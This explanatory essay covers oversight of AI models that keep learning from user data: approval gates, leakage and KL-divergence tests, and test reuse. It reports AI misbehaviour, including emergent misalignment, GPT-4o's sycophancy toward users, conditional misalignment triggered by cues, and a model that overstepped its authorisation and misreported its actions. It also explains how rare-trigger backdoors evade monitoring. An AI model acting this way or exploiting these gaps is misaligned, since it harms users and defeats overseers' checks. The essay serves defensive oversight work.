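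The last gate is a periodic full re-evaluation. People freeze one checkpoint and spend days on work that doesn't fit in a five-hour cycle, including attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave. If the checkpoint passes, it becomes the new baseline. The evaluators can see the drift, meaning all the changes that have accumulated since the old baseline, but they will miss a fault that appeared and disappeared in between. A lenient evaluation also does lasting damage, because it accepts the drift so far, and later drift is measured only from the new baseline. As a precaution, keeping the first baseline permanently and testing against it too takes little effort.

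If the training loop keeps running during a five-day evaluation, the evaluators will deliver a verdict on a version of the model that is 24 updates old. The release authority must either pause the loop during the evaluation or decide whether the verdict still applies to the updated model.

A developer could schedule full evaluations by how much the model has changed instead of by date. Costa's software schedules offline retraining this way, adding up the size of every accepted edit and starting when the total passes a limit. For evaluations, the total should measure changes in behaviour rather than in weights, since the MIT experiment showed that a tiny edit to the weights can change behaviour a lot.

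### What people have time to approve

A five-hour cycle produces 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 updates a day, or about 1,750 a year. If two reviewers each spend two hours on every update, review takes 4.8 × 4 = 19.2 person-hours a day, or about 7,000 a year, which is roughly four full-time jobs.

A company of Cursor's size could pay four salaries. Scheduling would be harder, because someone would have to be on shift for every update, including those that arrive at night and at weekends. If training waited for the reviewers, the cycle would grow from five hours to at least seven. Tab's cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours would produce 12 to 16 updates a day, which would take 48 to 64 person-hours to review, and each review would last at least as long as the cycle. Jain contrasts this pace with that of most other providers, which release a named model every few months. At four releases a year, the same two reviewers would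 spend a combined 16 hours on reviews.

The review workload could also grow with the number of model versions. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and ten such versions on the same cycle would need 192 person-hours of review a day.

A reviewer can read a set of test results in two hours, but looking for a secret loyalty takes far longer. Reviewers would mostly reread comparisons that software had already made, and after a few hundred harmless updates they would probably stop reading closely. A longer monthly review could use their time better. Ten evaluators working three eight-hour days each month would spend 240 hours, compared with about 580 for the two-hour reviews, and they would have time to investigate.

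The table applies this arithmetic to the six gates. The delays are estimates, since Cursor has not published how long each step takes.

| Gate | How often it comes up | Who or what decides | Who should hold it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and limits | Once, and when the plan changes | People, every time | Release authority | Days or weeks before the start |
| Data intake | Every cycle | Software; people read samples weekly | Data or security team outside training | Minutes |
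| Reward, filters, settings | When someone edits them | People, every time | A colleague of the author and an evaluator | None if the old settings stay in use |
| Promotion | 4.8 times a day | Software; people take the doubtful cases | Evaluation team, under rules set by the release authority | As long as the tests take |
| Small share of users | 4.8 times a day | Software; an engineer on call can stop it | Operations team | An hour or more |
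| Full re-evaluation | Monthly, or after a set amount of drift | People, every time | Evaluators outside training; release authority accepts the baseline | None, or days if the loop pauses |

People can approve every change to the plan or the training code, because those changes arrive only as fast as people write them, but they cannot usefully approve every batch of data or every candidate model.

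The monthly interval is safe only if the automatic gates catch gradual declines. If the tests miss any fall of less than 0.2 points in the refusal rate, as in the earlier example, ten updates could lower it by almost two points in about two days, and a month contains 146 updates. Comparing every candidate with the baseline would reveal this decline long before the evaluators returned. The evaluators could then focus on behaviour that the automatic tests don't measure.

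### Approving each model or approving the process

The release authority has to choose whether to approve a model or a process. Under model approval, it accepts one checkpoint based on evidence about that checkpoint. Under process approval, it accepts the plan, the data rules, the reward code and the tests, and any candidate that meets the conditions may then be released without a further decision.

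Process approval has advantages beyond the arithmetic. People can read a process, which they can't do with weights. An automatic test applies the same standard every time, even when a product launch creates pressure for an exception. Fixing a fault in the process benefits every later update. Some regulators already accept change plans in advance for similar reasons.

The case for model approval is that users interact with the model. Nobody can predict its behaviour from the training code alone, and the same code will produce a different model from next week's data. Someone who examines a particular checkpoint may notice a problem that the author of the training process never imagined. The approval also applies to one file with one hash, so nobody can later dispute what the release authority accepted.

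Process approval can fail even when everyone follows the process. Bad data can cause this, since even with a well-written reward and an honest training program, a model will learn whatever a group of dishonest users wants. Small changes that add up can also cause it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* that a bias too small to matter in one training cycle can grow over many, and that some of the resulting damage may be irreversible. Their examples include slight mismatches between the software that trains a model and the software that serves it, which can shift the model's behaviour without anyone deciding to change it.

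A developer can test for both failures before relying on process approval. For the first, engineers could run the whole process on an isolated copy, with 100 planted false examples among 10,000 honest ones. A similar mixture misled the model in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. For the second, they could run fifty updates in a row, each lowering the refusal rate by slightly less than the tests can detect, so that it falls by nearly ten points in total. The people who operate the gates should not know which runs contain the faults. If a faulty candidate reaches release, the process is not yet good enough to approve models on its own, and people need to examine checkpoints more often.

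A loop as fast as Composer's should use process approval for each update and model approval for each new baseline. The process approval should also lapse when, for example, the developer starts collecting a new kind of user signal or opens the product to a very different group of customers, because these changes alter the data even if the code stays the same.

### The comparison with software delivery

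Software companies faced a similar problem when they began releasing code many times a day. They adopted continuous delivery, in which a colleague reviews each change and an automated pipeline tests and releases it. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim) argues that this can satisfy separation of duties without an outside approval board or a separate operations team. The reviewer may belong to the same team but must not have helped write the change.

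The evidence for lighter approval is fairly strong. A research programme on software delivery reports in DORA's *Streamlining change approval* that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery, and that it found no evidence of fewer failed changes in return. Slow approval leads teams to save up their work and release it in larger batches, which are riskier. A weekly board for Composer would have the same effect, since each decision would cover about 34 updates' worth of learning. Even in finance, the rules concern roles more than committees. Malta's financial regulator, in MFSA's *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, tells firms to keep approvers separate from implementers and to operate formal change control. (The EU law and the research programme share only their initials.)

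Continuous delivery relies heavily on a colleague's review, and the colleague has to be able to read the change. A programmer can see that a new line of code skips a password check. When Cursor updates Composer, the training software adjusts all the weights, and a list of the differences would run to billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. A colleague reviewing the update has only the code that produced it and the test results. In a passage that Superwise's *Putting together a continuous ML stack* reproduces, Google Cloud says that models "can decay in more ways than conventional software systems" because the data they receive keep changing. It recommends monitoring models in use, and sending alerts or rolling back when they stray from expectations.

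DORA's finding about failed changes also applies only partly here. It concerns changes that visibly disrupt a service and force engineers to repair it. An update that gave a model a secret loyalty would count as a success, because the model would keep working.

The comparison holds much better for the parts of the loop that people write. Engineers can review reward code and data filters as they review other software, and same-day review by a colleague is a good standard for both. They can also keep more of what a system learns in readable form. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent's notes and tools from changes to its surrounding software and changes to its weights. It finds that the deeper a change goes, the more decisions it can affect and the harder it is to trace or reverse. Most of the products it surveyed mainly use the shallower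 kinds. Ghifiardi and Rachman require their developers to try a better prompt first, then better evidence for the model to read, and to train weights only after measuring both and finding them insufficient.

This approach works only if the readable changes stay outside the weights. In Costa's design, each edit to the instructions goes through the rating test and can be vetoed. Once enough edits accumulate, the software trains them into the model and deploys the result. The published algorithm includes no separate test of the new weights.

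### A working copy that learns and a committed copy that serves

A developer can also recreate the handoff by keeping two copies of the model. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a working copy that learns continuously and a committed copy that serves users. The software scores both on recent labelled examples held out of training, and the working copy replaces the committed one only if it scores strictly higher. The release authority again has a fixed file to examine at a definite moment. If the review takes a day, the working copy can keep learning while users stay on the committed copy.

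Xie claims only that no update reaches users if it scored below the incumbent on the examples used at the time. The design doesn't limit how much the model may forget. Because the examples are always recent, a model could improve every month on current requests while losing an ability that nobody has needed lately. A candidate could also be promoted by luck, since a "strictly higher" score can mean one more correct answer. Xie worked alone and with very small models, and assumed an operator who might be careless but was honest. The design protects users from a dishonest operator only if someone outside the training team chooses and keeps the test examples.

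The idea is also hard to apply to Composer because Cursor wants to train each model on data from that same model, and a working copy that serves nobody produces no such data. Jackson and colleagues could train it on the committed copy's conversations, but these become more outdated with every update to the working copy. Or they could let the working copy serve a small share of customers, who would then be using weights no one had approved. At a 5 per cent share, collecting the same amount of data would also take twenty times as long.

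Promoting a new committed copy once a day might be a reasonable compromise. The working copy would never get more than about five updates ahead, and review would take two people two hours each, or four person-hours a day, all within office hours. It is unclear whether the training could tolerate data up to a day old, because Cursor has not published how quickly its results worsen as the data ages.

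### Evidence, decision and rollback

The survey by Jiang and colleagues, mostly at Huawei, places gates like these in a repeating cycle. Monitoring reveals a reason to update, such as an incident or a change in users' needs. Before training begins, the team plans the update, sets a budget and defines what would count as an unacceptable regression. After training, evaluators compare the candidate with earlier versions on capability, safety and cost. The developer then releases it in stages and keeps the previous version ready to restore.

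The release decision rests on the evaluations, any regressions and the diagnosis of their causes. The team also records what changed in the data and the training objective, what effect it expects and who approved the update. Jiang and colleagues want developers to stop treating deployment as the default outcome, so a candidate without adequate evidence would not be released. They also propose a gate on how much capacity to learn the model has left, since repeated updates can reduce it without users noticing.

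At Composer's pace, this would mean about 1,750 packages a year. Software would have to assemble them, and people would read most of them only when something went wrong. For example, if the monthly evaluators found that the model had become worse at refusing dangerous requests, they could search the month's 146 dated records for the updates that contributed.

The cycle is a proposal that Jiang and colleagues have not tested as a whole. They reviewed public documents on more than 20 models but left this part of the scheme out of the comparison, so they don't report how many developers follow it. They also don't say which team should make the release decision. A training team could complete every step, file every record and approve its own updates, so a developer who adopts the cycle has to add separation of duties.

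## Testing an update before it replaces the running model

On a five-hour update cycle, software makes most of the decisions about which updates to deploy, so those decisions depend heavily on what it can measure. It can score an updated model on tests with known answers, try it on dangerous or misleading requests, and calculate how far its behaviour has moved from the running model's. It can't block a fault that nobody measures, which is how the GPT-4o update that flattered users got through OpenAI's tests.

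The usual regression test gives the running model and the candidate the same fixed questions and blocks the candidate if its score is too much lower. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to compare them on live requests with less human marking. When the two models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so people need to mark only the requests on which the answers differ. If the models disagree on 1 per cent of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one percentage point, and a developer who can tolerate that doesn't need any answers marked. In replayed audits, 56 per cent of harmless updates passed without any marked answers. Harder cases took a median of 327 marked answers, compared with 2,906 when people marked a random sample. The method works for answers that are right or wrong, but not for the quality of a conversation, and the largest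 language model in the trials had only 1.4 billion weights.

The total score can also stay the same when many answers change, for example if an update corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others. To find such changes, a developer has to compare the candidate's answers directly with those of the running model.

### Measuring distance from the incumbent

The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. KL divergence compares two models' probabilities, and gives the most weight to the tokens that the first model considers likely:

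D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two models assign to token x, and the sum covers all tokens. The result is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical, and it grows as they diverge. It is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2.

Suppose the incumbent would refuse a certain request with probability 0.9 and comply with probability 0.1, while the candidate's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

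0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 nats

Refusal is still the candidate's most likely response, so a test that recorded only the most likely response would show no change. KL divergence does register the change, but it measures only the size of a change, not whether it is good. The opposite update, raising the probability of refusal from 0.6 to 0.9, would score higher, at 0.31 nats, although it makes the model more cautious.

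Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, built a gate that gives each update a budget. Their updates are LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train separately and then merge into the model. Before each merge, the software calculates one of three measures of forgetting, which the developer chooses:

- the drop in exact matches, meaning the fall in the share of earlier questions that the model answers correctly;
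- the increase in bits per token that the model needs to encode its own answers, which shows a loss of confidence;
- the KL divergence between the updated model and the earlier one.

If the update is within budget, the software merges all of it. Otherwise it looks for the largest fraction of the update that stays within budget, down to one tenth, and rejects the update if none does.

Hoy and Celik tested the gates on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, in 12 runs of eight updates each. The gains in accuracy over the eight updates added up to 0.397 with the exact-match gate, 0.216 with the bits gate and 0.154 with the KL gate, or about five, three and two percentage points per update. When they tightened the KL budget from 0.7 to 0.5 bits per token, the total fell to −0.201, so the updated models did worse than the original.

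Hoy and Celik provide weak evidence that gating works. They tried two budgets for each gate and put the better result in the main text. They report no run without a gate, so readers can't tell how much forgetting the gates prevented. With only 12 runs, the margin of error is larger than the gain for most steps.

The runs show two practical problems with budgets. The KL gate allowed each update 0.7 bits per token, but after eight updates the model had moved 1.56 bits per token from the original. The exact-match gate, at its better setting, passed 43 of 84 updates whole and shrank the other 41. Shrinking an update lets a fast training loop continue, but it produces a model that the other tests haven't checked, so the software has to run them on the shrunken version.

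### Declaring where an update may change decisions

A budget limits how much an update changes but not where. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, a preprint from November 2026, propose a test of location. Before training, the developer declares a change envelope E, such as all medical questions, and publishes a hash of its definition. After training, software runs both models on live requests outside E and counts how often their decisions differ. That share is the leakage:

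λ(E) = P(decision changes | x outside E)

The test compares the models with each other, so it doesn't need a set of correct answers. It also counts an improvement outside the envelope as leakage, because it can't distinguish improvements from other changes. The hash prevents the developer from redrawing the envelope afterwards to include whatever changed, which would reduce the leakage to zero. A developer could also cheat by declaring an envelope that covers everything, so each result must include the share of traffic inside the envelope.

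A limit on total change can't do the same job, because a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. If m is the share of requests inside the envelope and λᵢₙ is the share of those on which the decision changes, the total share of changed decisions is

φ = m · λᵢₙ + (1 − m) · λ

Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B on a new filing rule, under which science and technology news counts as business news. News questions made up 8.9 per cent of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7 per cent of the decisions on them, which is 2.1 per cent of all decisions (0.089 × 0.237). A 2 per cent limit on changes across all decisions would therefore have blocked this update even if it had changed no decisions on other topics. A 5 per cent limit could have let it through, but would also allow an update that left every news decision the same and changed nearly 5.5 per cent of the others.

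### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice questions in eleven domains as traffic, and counted the option a model preferred as its decision. Ordinary LoRA updates for medicine, law and the filing rule mostly changed decisions outside the declared scope, with only 7 to 36 per cent of the changes inside it.

The medical update to the Qwen model changed 22.1 per cent of decisions on medical questions and 9.9 per cent of decisions on everything else. Little of the change outside medicine was noise, since rounding differences altered only 0.7 per cent of decisions when the researchers reran the unchanged model with the questions grouped into different batches. A regression test would probably have passed the update because accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, even though 7.7 per cent of the decisions there switched between right and wrong.

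The filing rule leaked more, changing 21.8 per cent of decisions outside news. In the training questions, "science and technology" was always option D and "business" was always option C, so the model had partly learned to choose C over D whatever the subject. Shuffling the options reduced the leakage to 7.9 per cent. The fixed order was a routine choice that, like the two flaws in Composer's reward, taught the model something nobody intended.

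Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants with different models and training methods, and ranked them by leakage and by their average KL divergence from the incumbent on requests outside the envelope. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical order. This is partly because a decision can change only if the KL divergence on that request is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its two best options. A tiny shift can therefore be enough when the incumbent is nearly undecided. In the refusal example, g is 0.8, so a change of decision needs at least 0.32 nats, and the update's 0.23 was too little.

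Most common remedies did not limit KL divergence in the right place. Usama and Qadir tried lower learning rates, smaller fractions of each update, old answers mixed into the training data, and KL penalties on the training prompts. For the filing rule, each of these either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Anchoring worked better. During training, the software also gives the model ordinary requests in the same format as live traffic, and penalises it for moving away from the incumbent's probabilities:

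total loss = task loss + β × average D(incumbent ‖ candidate)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 10, leakage fell from 9.9 to 1.4 per cent for the medical update and from 21.8 to 1.1 per cent for the filing rule. None of the plain LoRA updates could be certified as leaking below 5 per cent. All six anchored updates in the main comparison were certified below that level, after 200 to 1,750 requests, but only one was also certified at 2 per cent. On Qwen, anchoring reduced the gain on medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. It also did not reliably bring leakage below 5 per cent on a third model, Mistral-7B.

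The results on reinforcement learning are the most relevant to a loop like Composer's. When the reward depended on a single decision, plain reinforcement learning leaked 5.0 to 27.3 per cent, less than the matching imitation updates did in all eight comparisons. Anchoring reduced this to between 1.2 and 4.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changed at most 2 per cent of multiple-choice decisions on the two stronger models, but it changed the substance of 8.9 to 12.1 per cent of short factual answers outside mathematics, compared with about 5 per cent from regrouping alone.

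No update earned a certificate on open-ended chat, even at 10 per cent. Even without an update, regrouping the requests changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of the model's replies, because a small rounding difference early in a long reply can alter everything after it. A coding model also writes long outputs, so its evaluators would need to extract decisions from them, such as whether the model refuses, which tool it calls, or whether its code contains a known type of security flaw. Usama and Qadir suggest summarising replies as decisions but have not tested this on a coding agent. Their traffic came from benchmarks, and each update used at most a few thousand examples, far less data than a Composer cycle uses.

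### How many requests a leakage test needs

Suppose the release authority allows 2 per cent leakage and accepts a 5 per cent risk of passing an update that leaks more. Suppose also that the candidate leaks nothing, so the evaluators never see a changed decision outside the envelope. If the true leakage were 2 per cent, the chance of seeing no change in n requests would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 149. Evaluators who had agreed to check the results only once could stop after 149 requests.

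In practice, software checks the count continuously, and each check gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir's main test stays valid however often the evaluators check, and it needs 451 requests. If the evaluators fix the 2 per cent limit in advance, they can use a one-sided test that needs only 172. All these requests must come from outside the envelope. For the medical update, 18.4 per cent of traffic is inside it, so 451 usable requests require about 553 in total.

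The table gives results from Usama and Qadir's simulations, in which the software checked after every five requests. The first three rows give the median number of requests before an update passed.

| True leakage | Main test | One-sided test | Ordinary test, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 455 | 175 | 150 |
| 1% | 2,340 | 1,070 | 390 |
| 1.5% | 10,350 | 5,310 | 1,030 |
| 2% (should not pass) | Passes 0.05% of the time | Passes 3.3% | Passes 33% |

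The ordinary test is the fastest, but it wrongly passes a third of borderline updates. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally check a running test and stop when the result looks good. The evaluation team should therefore choose the stopping rule before the test begins, and the training team should not be able to restart the test.

A popular product can collect a large enough sample quickly. At 1 per cent of Tab's traffic, 451 requests would arrive in about ten seconds. The tests in Usama and Qadir's study suggest that most real updates leak a little, which makes them harder to approve than perfectly contained ones.

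### How small changes add up

Usama and Qadir also show how to combine certificates. Outside all the declared envelopes, the share of decisions that differ from the original model's can't exceed the sum of the leakages:

drift after T updates ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_T

If the release authority allows 10 per cent drift and each update is certified to add at most 2 per cent, the certified total reaches the limit after five updates, or 25 hours on a five-hour cycle. After 50 updates, or a little over ten days, the total reaches 100 per cent and no longer limits drift.

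This is a problem for monthly evaluations. For a month's sum to stay within 10 per cent, each of the 146 updates could leak no more than about 0.07 per cent. Regrouping the questions changes ten times as many decisions even without an update, so an evaluator would have to remove that noise before certifying such a small figure.

The sum of the certificates is a worst case because it assumes that each update changes different decisions and that no later update reverses any of those changes. When Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates in a row to the Qwen model, it drifted by 4.3 per cent, while the sum allowed 12.0 per cent. By comparing the final model directly with the original, they could certify that drift was below 5.2 per cent. Four plain updates produced 19.0 per cent drift on Qwen and 41.1 per cent on Llama.

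The direct comparison with the baseline is therefore the better guide to when a fast loop should stop for a full evaluation. The release authority also needs to limit the combined size of the envelopes. If one update's envelope covers medicine, the next covers law and a third covers news, the region where drift is measured shrinks each time.

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem, which they call bio-creep. A new drug can win approval by being almost as good as an existing one, so a series of approvals can lead to a much worse drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software that keeps learning. Bio-creep occurred frequently under simple rules, such as comparing each update with the current version or with the first approved version. Comparing with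 the first version keeps the standard from falling, but a developer who submits enough candidates will eventually get a bad one approved by chance.

Rules that spread a fixed allowance for error over the whole series of tests controlled bio-creep without blocking many good updates. Usama and Qadir similarly accept less risk at each successive update. Under their formula, a perfectly contained candidate would need about 900 requests by the fiftieth update, instead of 451. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same. A company that gains new customers every week can't assume its data will meet that condition.

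### Why tests wear out, and who should hold them

A test gives a fair result only if nobody has used its earlier results to choose or improve the candidate. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good candidates, each of which would answer 70 per cent of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 500 questions, chance typically moves a score by about two points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 100 will be about five points too high, and the developer will mistake luck for improvement.

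An update loop produces this effect without deliberate selection. A candidate with a lucky score replaces the running model, training continues from there, and engineers adjust the reward whenever a candidate fails. After a few hundred cycles, the model and its training code partly fit the specific questions in the test. Balachandran describes fixed test suites as "exhausted by repeated use". In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan gave the same warning about repeated safety evaluations, especially where the results feed back into training.

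Leakage tests can avoid this problem by using new requests each time, which is easy because nobody has to mark them. No candidate can have trained on these requests, but in a loop like Composer's, any customer request may become training data. Someone outside the training team therefore has to set aside a random share of requests before the rest reach the training system.

Evaluators can reuse one set of requests, but each update raises the number of requests they need, until the set is too small. Each cycle can end in promotion or rejection, so the number of possible histories doubles with every update. Usama and Qadir's method stays valid if the evaluators divide their allowance for error by that number. After the 34 updates of a single week, there are about 17 billion possible histories, and a perfectly contained candidate would need just over 2,000 requests to pass.

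New traffic is less useful for safety tests because few customers ask a coding assistant how to make a weapon. Specialists have to write most of these prompts, so they are expensive to replace. The evaluation team should keep them on systems that the training team can't read. The training team would submit a candidate and learn whether it passed and which kind of test it failed, but would not see the prompts. Each result still reveals a little about the prompts, so the evaluators should log every submission, replace some of the prompts regularly, and keep a second set for the periodic full evaluation. If candidates score much better on the routine set than on the second one, and the two sets are equally hard, the routine set is no longer a reliable test.

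Chan suggests checks that take fewer resources, so they could be run often. In metamorphic testing, evaluators change a detail that shouldn't matter and check that the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should follow the same traffic laws by day and by night, even after the laws change. Evaluators of a coding model could reword a dangerous request or move it into a code comment, and software could generate new versions for every cycle. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough on their own.

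The release authority should keep the record of what the developer promised before training, including the envelope, the leakage limit and the stopping rule. Usama and Qadir left the leakage limit out of their hashes and had to apply a stricter test to make up for it.

### Why harmless-looking updates need safety tests

An update can weaken a model's safety training even if the update's data have nothing to do with safety. Chan and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) both cite earlier research which found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to comply with dangerous requests. Chan also mentions a programmer who used a small collection of web text to turn the open model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a raw pretrained model.

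The effect is sometimes small. Usama and Qadir's medical updates changed 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of refusal decisions on 720 unsafe prompts, compared with 0.3 to 1.0 per cent from regrouping alone. The changes went in both directions, and anchoring made no measurable difference. But a loop like the one in the CodeBot example could push refusals the same way at every update.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers who discovered it fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then answered some ordinary questions by telling users to electrocute themselves or calling for the eradication of humanity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect under reinforcement learning, the method that Cursor uses. Hillel and colleagues showed that dishonest votes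 can teach a small model to write insecure code, so a coding model that learns from its users could plausibly develop emergent misalignment, although nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence from dishonest votes to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated the increase as a share of the room left for it to increase:

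shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and bigger models were not consistently safer. Qwen's low result may reflect the training method, since LoRA left parts of its unusual architecture untouched.

Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment with only eight questions and report a single score. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of zero but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on one of the mathematics datasets also gave zero but shifted deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Such changes would pass a gate that relied on the single score, so a gate needs a separate limit for each behaviour.

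In the comparison group, which Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with good answers, the shifts stayed close to zero. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be a risk of bad training data rather than of every update. But in a live loop, people have read only a tiny sample of the training data. The researchers trained each combination only once and relied on language models to judge the answers.

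Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on response length. After the researchers corrected for length, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Evaluators should therefore check that a change in answer length or format doesn't explain a good safety score.

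Other work tries to prevent the problem during training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares four ways of restraining a model while it learns, including a KL penalty. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent.

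Some remedies hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three of them: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which means asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. Each could produce a model that passed standard tests but was broadly misaligned when the prompt contained a particular cue. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, models trained only on harmful examples with triggers also misbehaved much less when the trigger was missing, so this can happen without mixing in good data.

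Update loops apply two of those remedies automatically, because each batch mixes good data with any bad data it contains, and later batches add more good data. A bad batch could therefore leave a model misaligned in some contexts long after it starts passing its safety tests again. Evaluators can look for this by placing safety questions in settings that resemble the training data, such as inside a code file, but the cues that trigger the misalignment are hard to predict.

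### What the tests miss about a hidden goal

A hidden goal with a rare trigger is even harder to detect, as Lamerton and Roger's audits for a secret loyalty suggested. If the trigger appears in one request in a million, a sample of 451 requests has less than a one in 2,000 chance of containing it. Evaluators would need about three million requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A 2 per cent leakage limit would allow 60,000 changed decisions in a sample of that size, so any caused by the trigger would be easy to overlook. On a service as busy as Tab, the same trigger would appear about 400 times a day.

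No amount of testing on normal traffic would reveal a trigger that ordinary customers never type. Average KL divergence also misses rare triggers, because a large change on one request in a million hardly affects the average.

An insider might put the hidden behaviour inside the envelope, where changes don't count as leakage. A coding model's envelope would probably include most coding tasks, which are also where a backdoor would be most useful. The evaluators would then depend on tests of whether the changes inside the envelope are correct, and those tests would have to include the trigger to catch the backdoor.

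An average can hide even a fairly common change. One of Usama and Qadir's updates, which taught the Qwen model a set of false facts, had an overall leakage of only 5.3 per cent but changed about 90 per cent of decisions on questions closely related to those facts. Evaluators can set separate limits for sensitive subjects, such as named politicians, the developer's competitors or security-critical code, but only for subjects they think of in advance.

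## Deciding who signs off on which change

Even with good tests, someone has to decide what to do when the scores look fine but an experienced tester is uneasy. OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It relied on the scores and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

### How OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update

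OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full account of how a company approved an update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each combining many small changes that it had first tested separately. The update described in the paper used fresher data and relied more on memory and user feedback, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

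OpenAI reviewed its candidate models in four ways. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations tested mainly for harm a malicious user could do. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test.

The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they mentioned tone and style, not sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process.

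The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in an earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It also admitted there that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

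In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. He has a point, although a company that cancelled a launch whenever someone had a bad feeling about it would release very little. The A/B test deserved less trust than it got because, like Cursor's A/B test of Composer, it measured the kind of user reaction that the training had rewarded. It was therefore not an independent check, even if different people ran the training and the test.

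The account also doesn't name the person or role that made the decision. OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch the model", and doesn't mention the expert testers having any power to delay the launch while someone looked into their doubts.

### Whether the promised reforms held

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour at every launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality would block a release even if nobody could measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

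The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best public evidence that the first promise had some effect. In internal tests, the model exceeded its remit. It also sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe, and was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user, as reported by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence on difficult tasks and the risk of unauthorised action.

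OpenAI therefore did block a launch because of a model's behaviour, but this decision was easier than the one in 2025. The tests had measured the faults in Astra, so the scores did not conflict with the experts' judgement. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which was less than a month old. The harder promise was to stop a model that scores well but that experienced people distrust, and there is no public example of OpenAI doing that.

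OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company gave real use more weight than its earlier test results, but only after the failures had happened.

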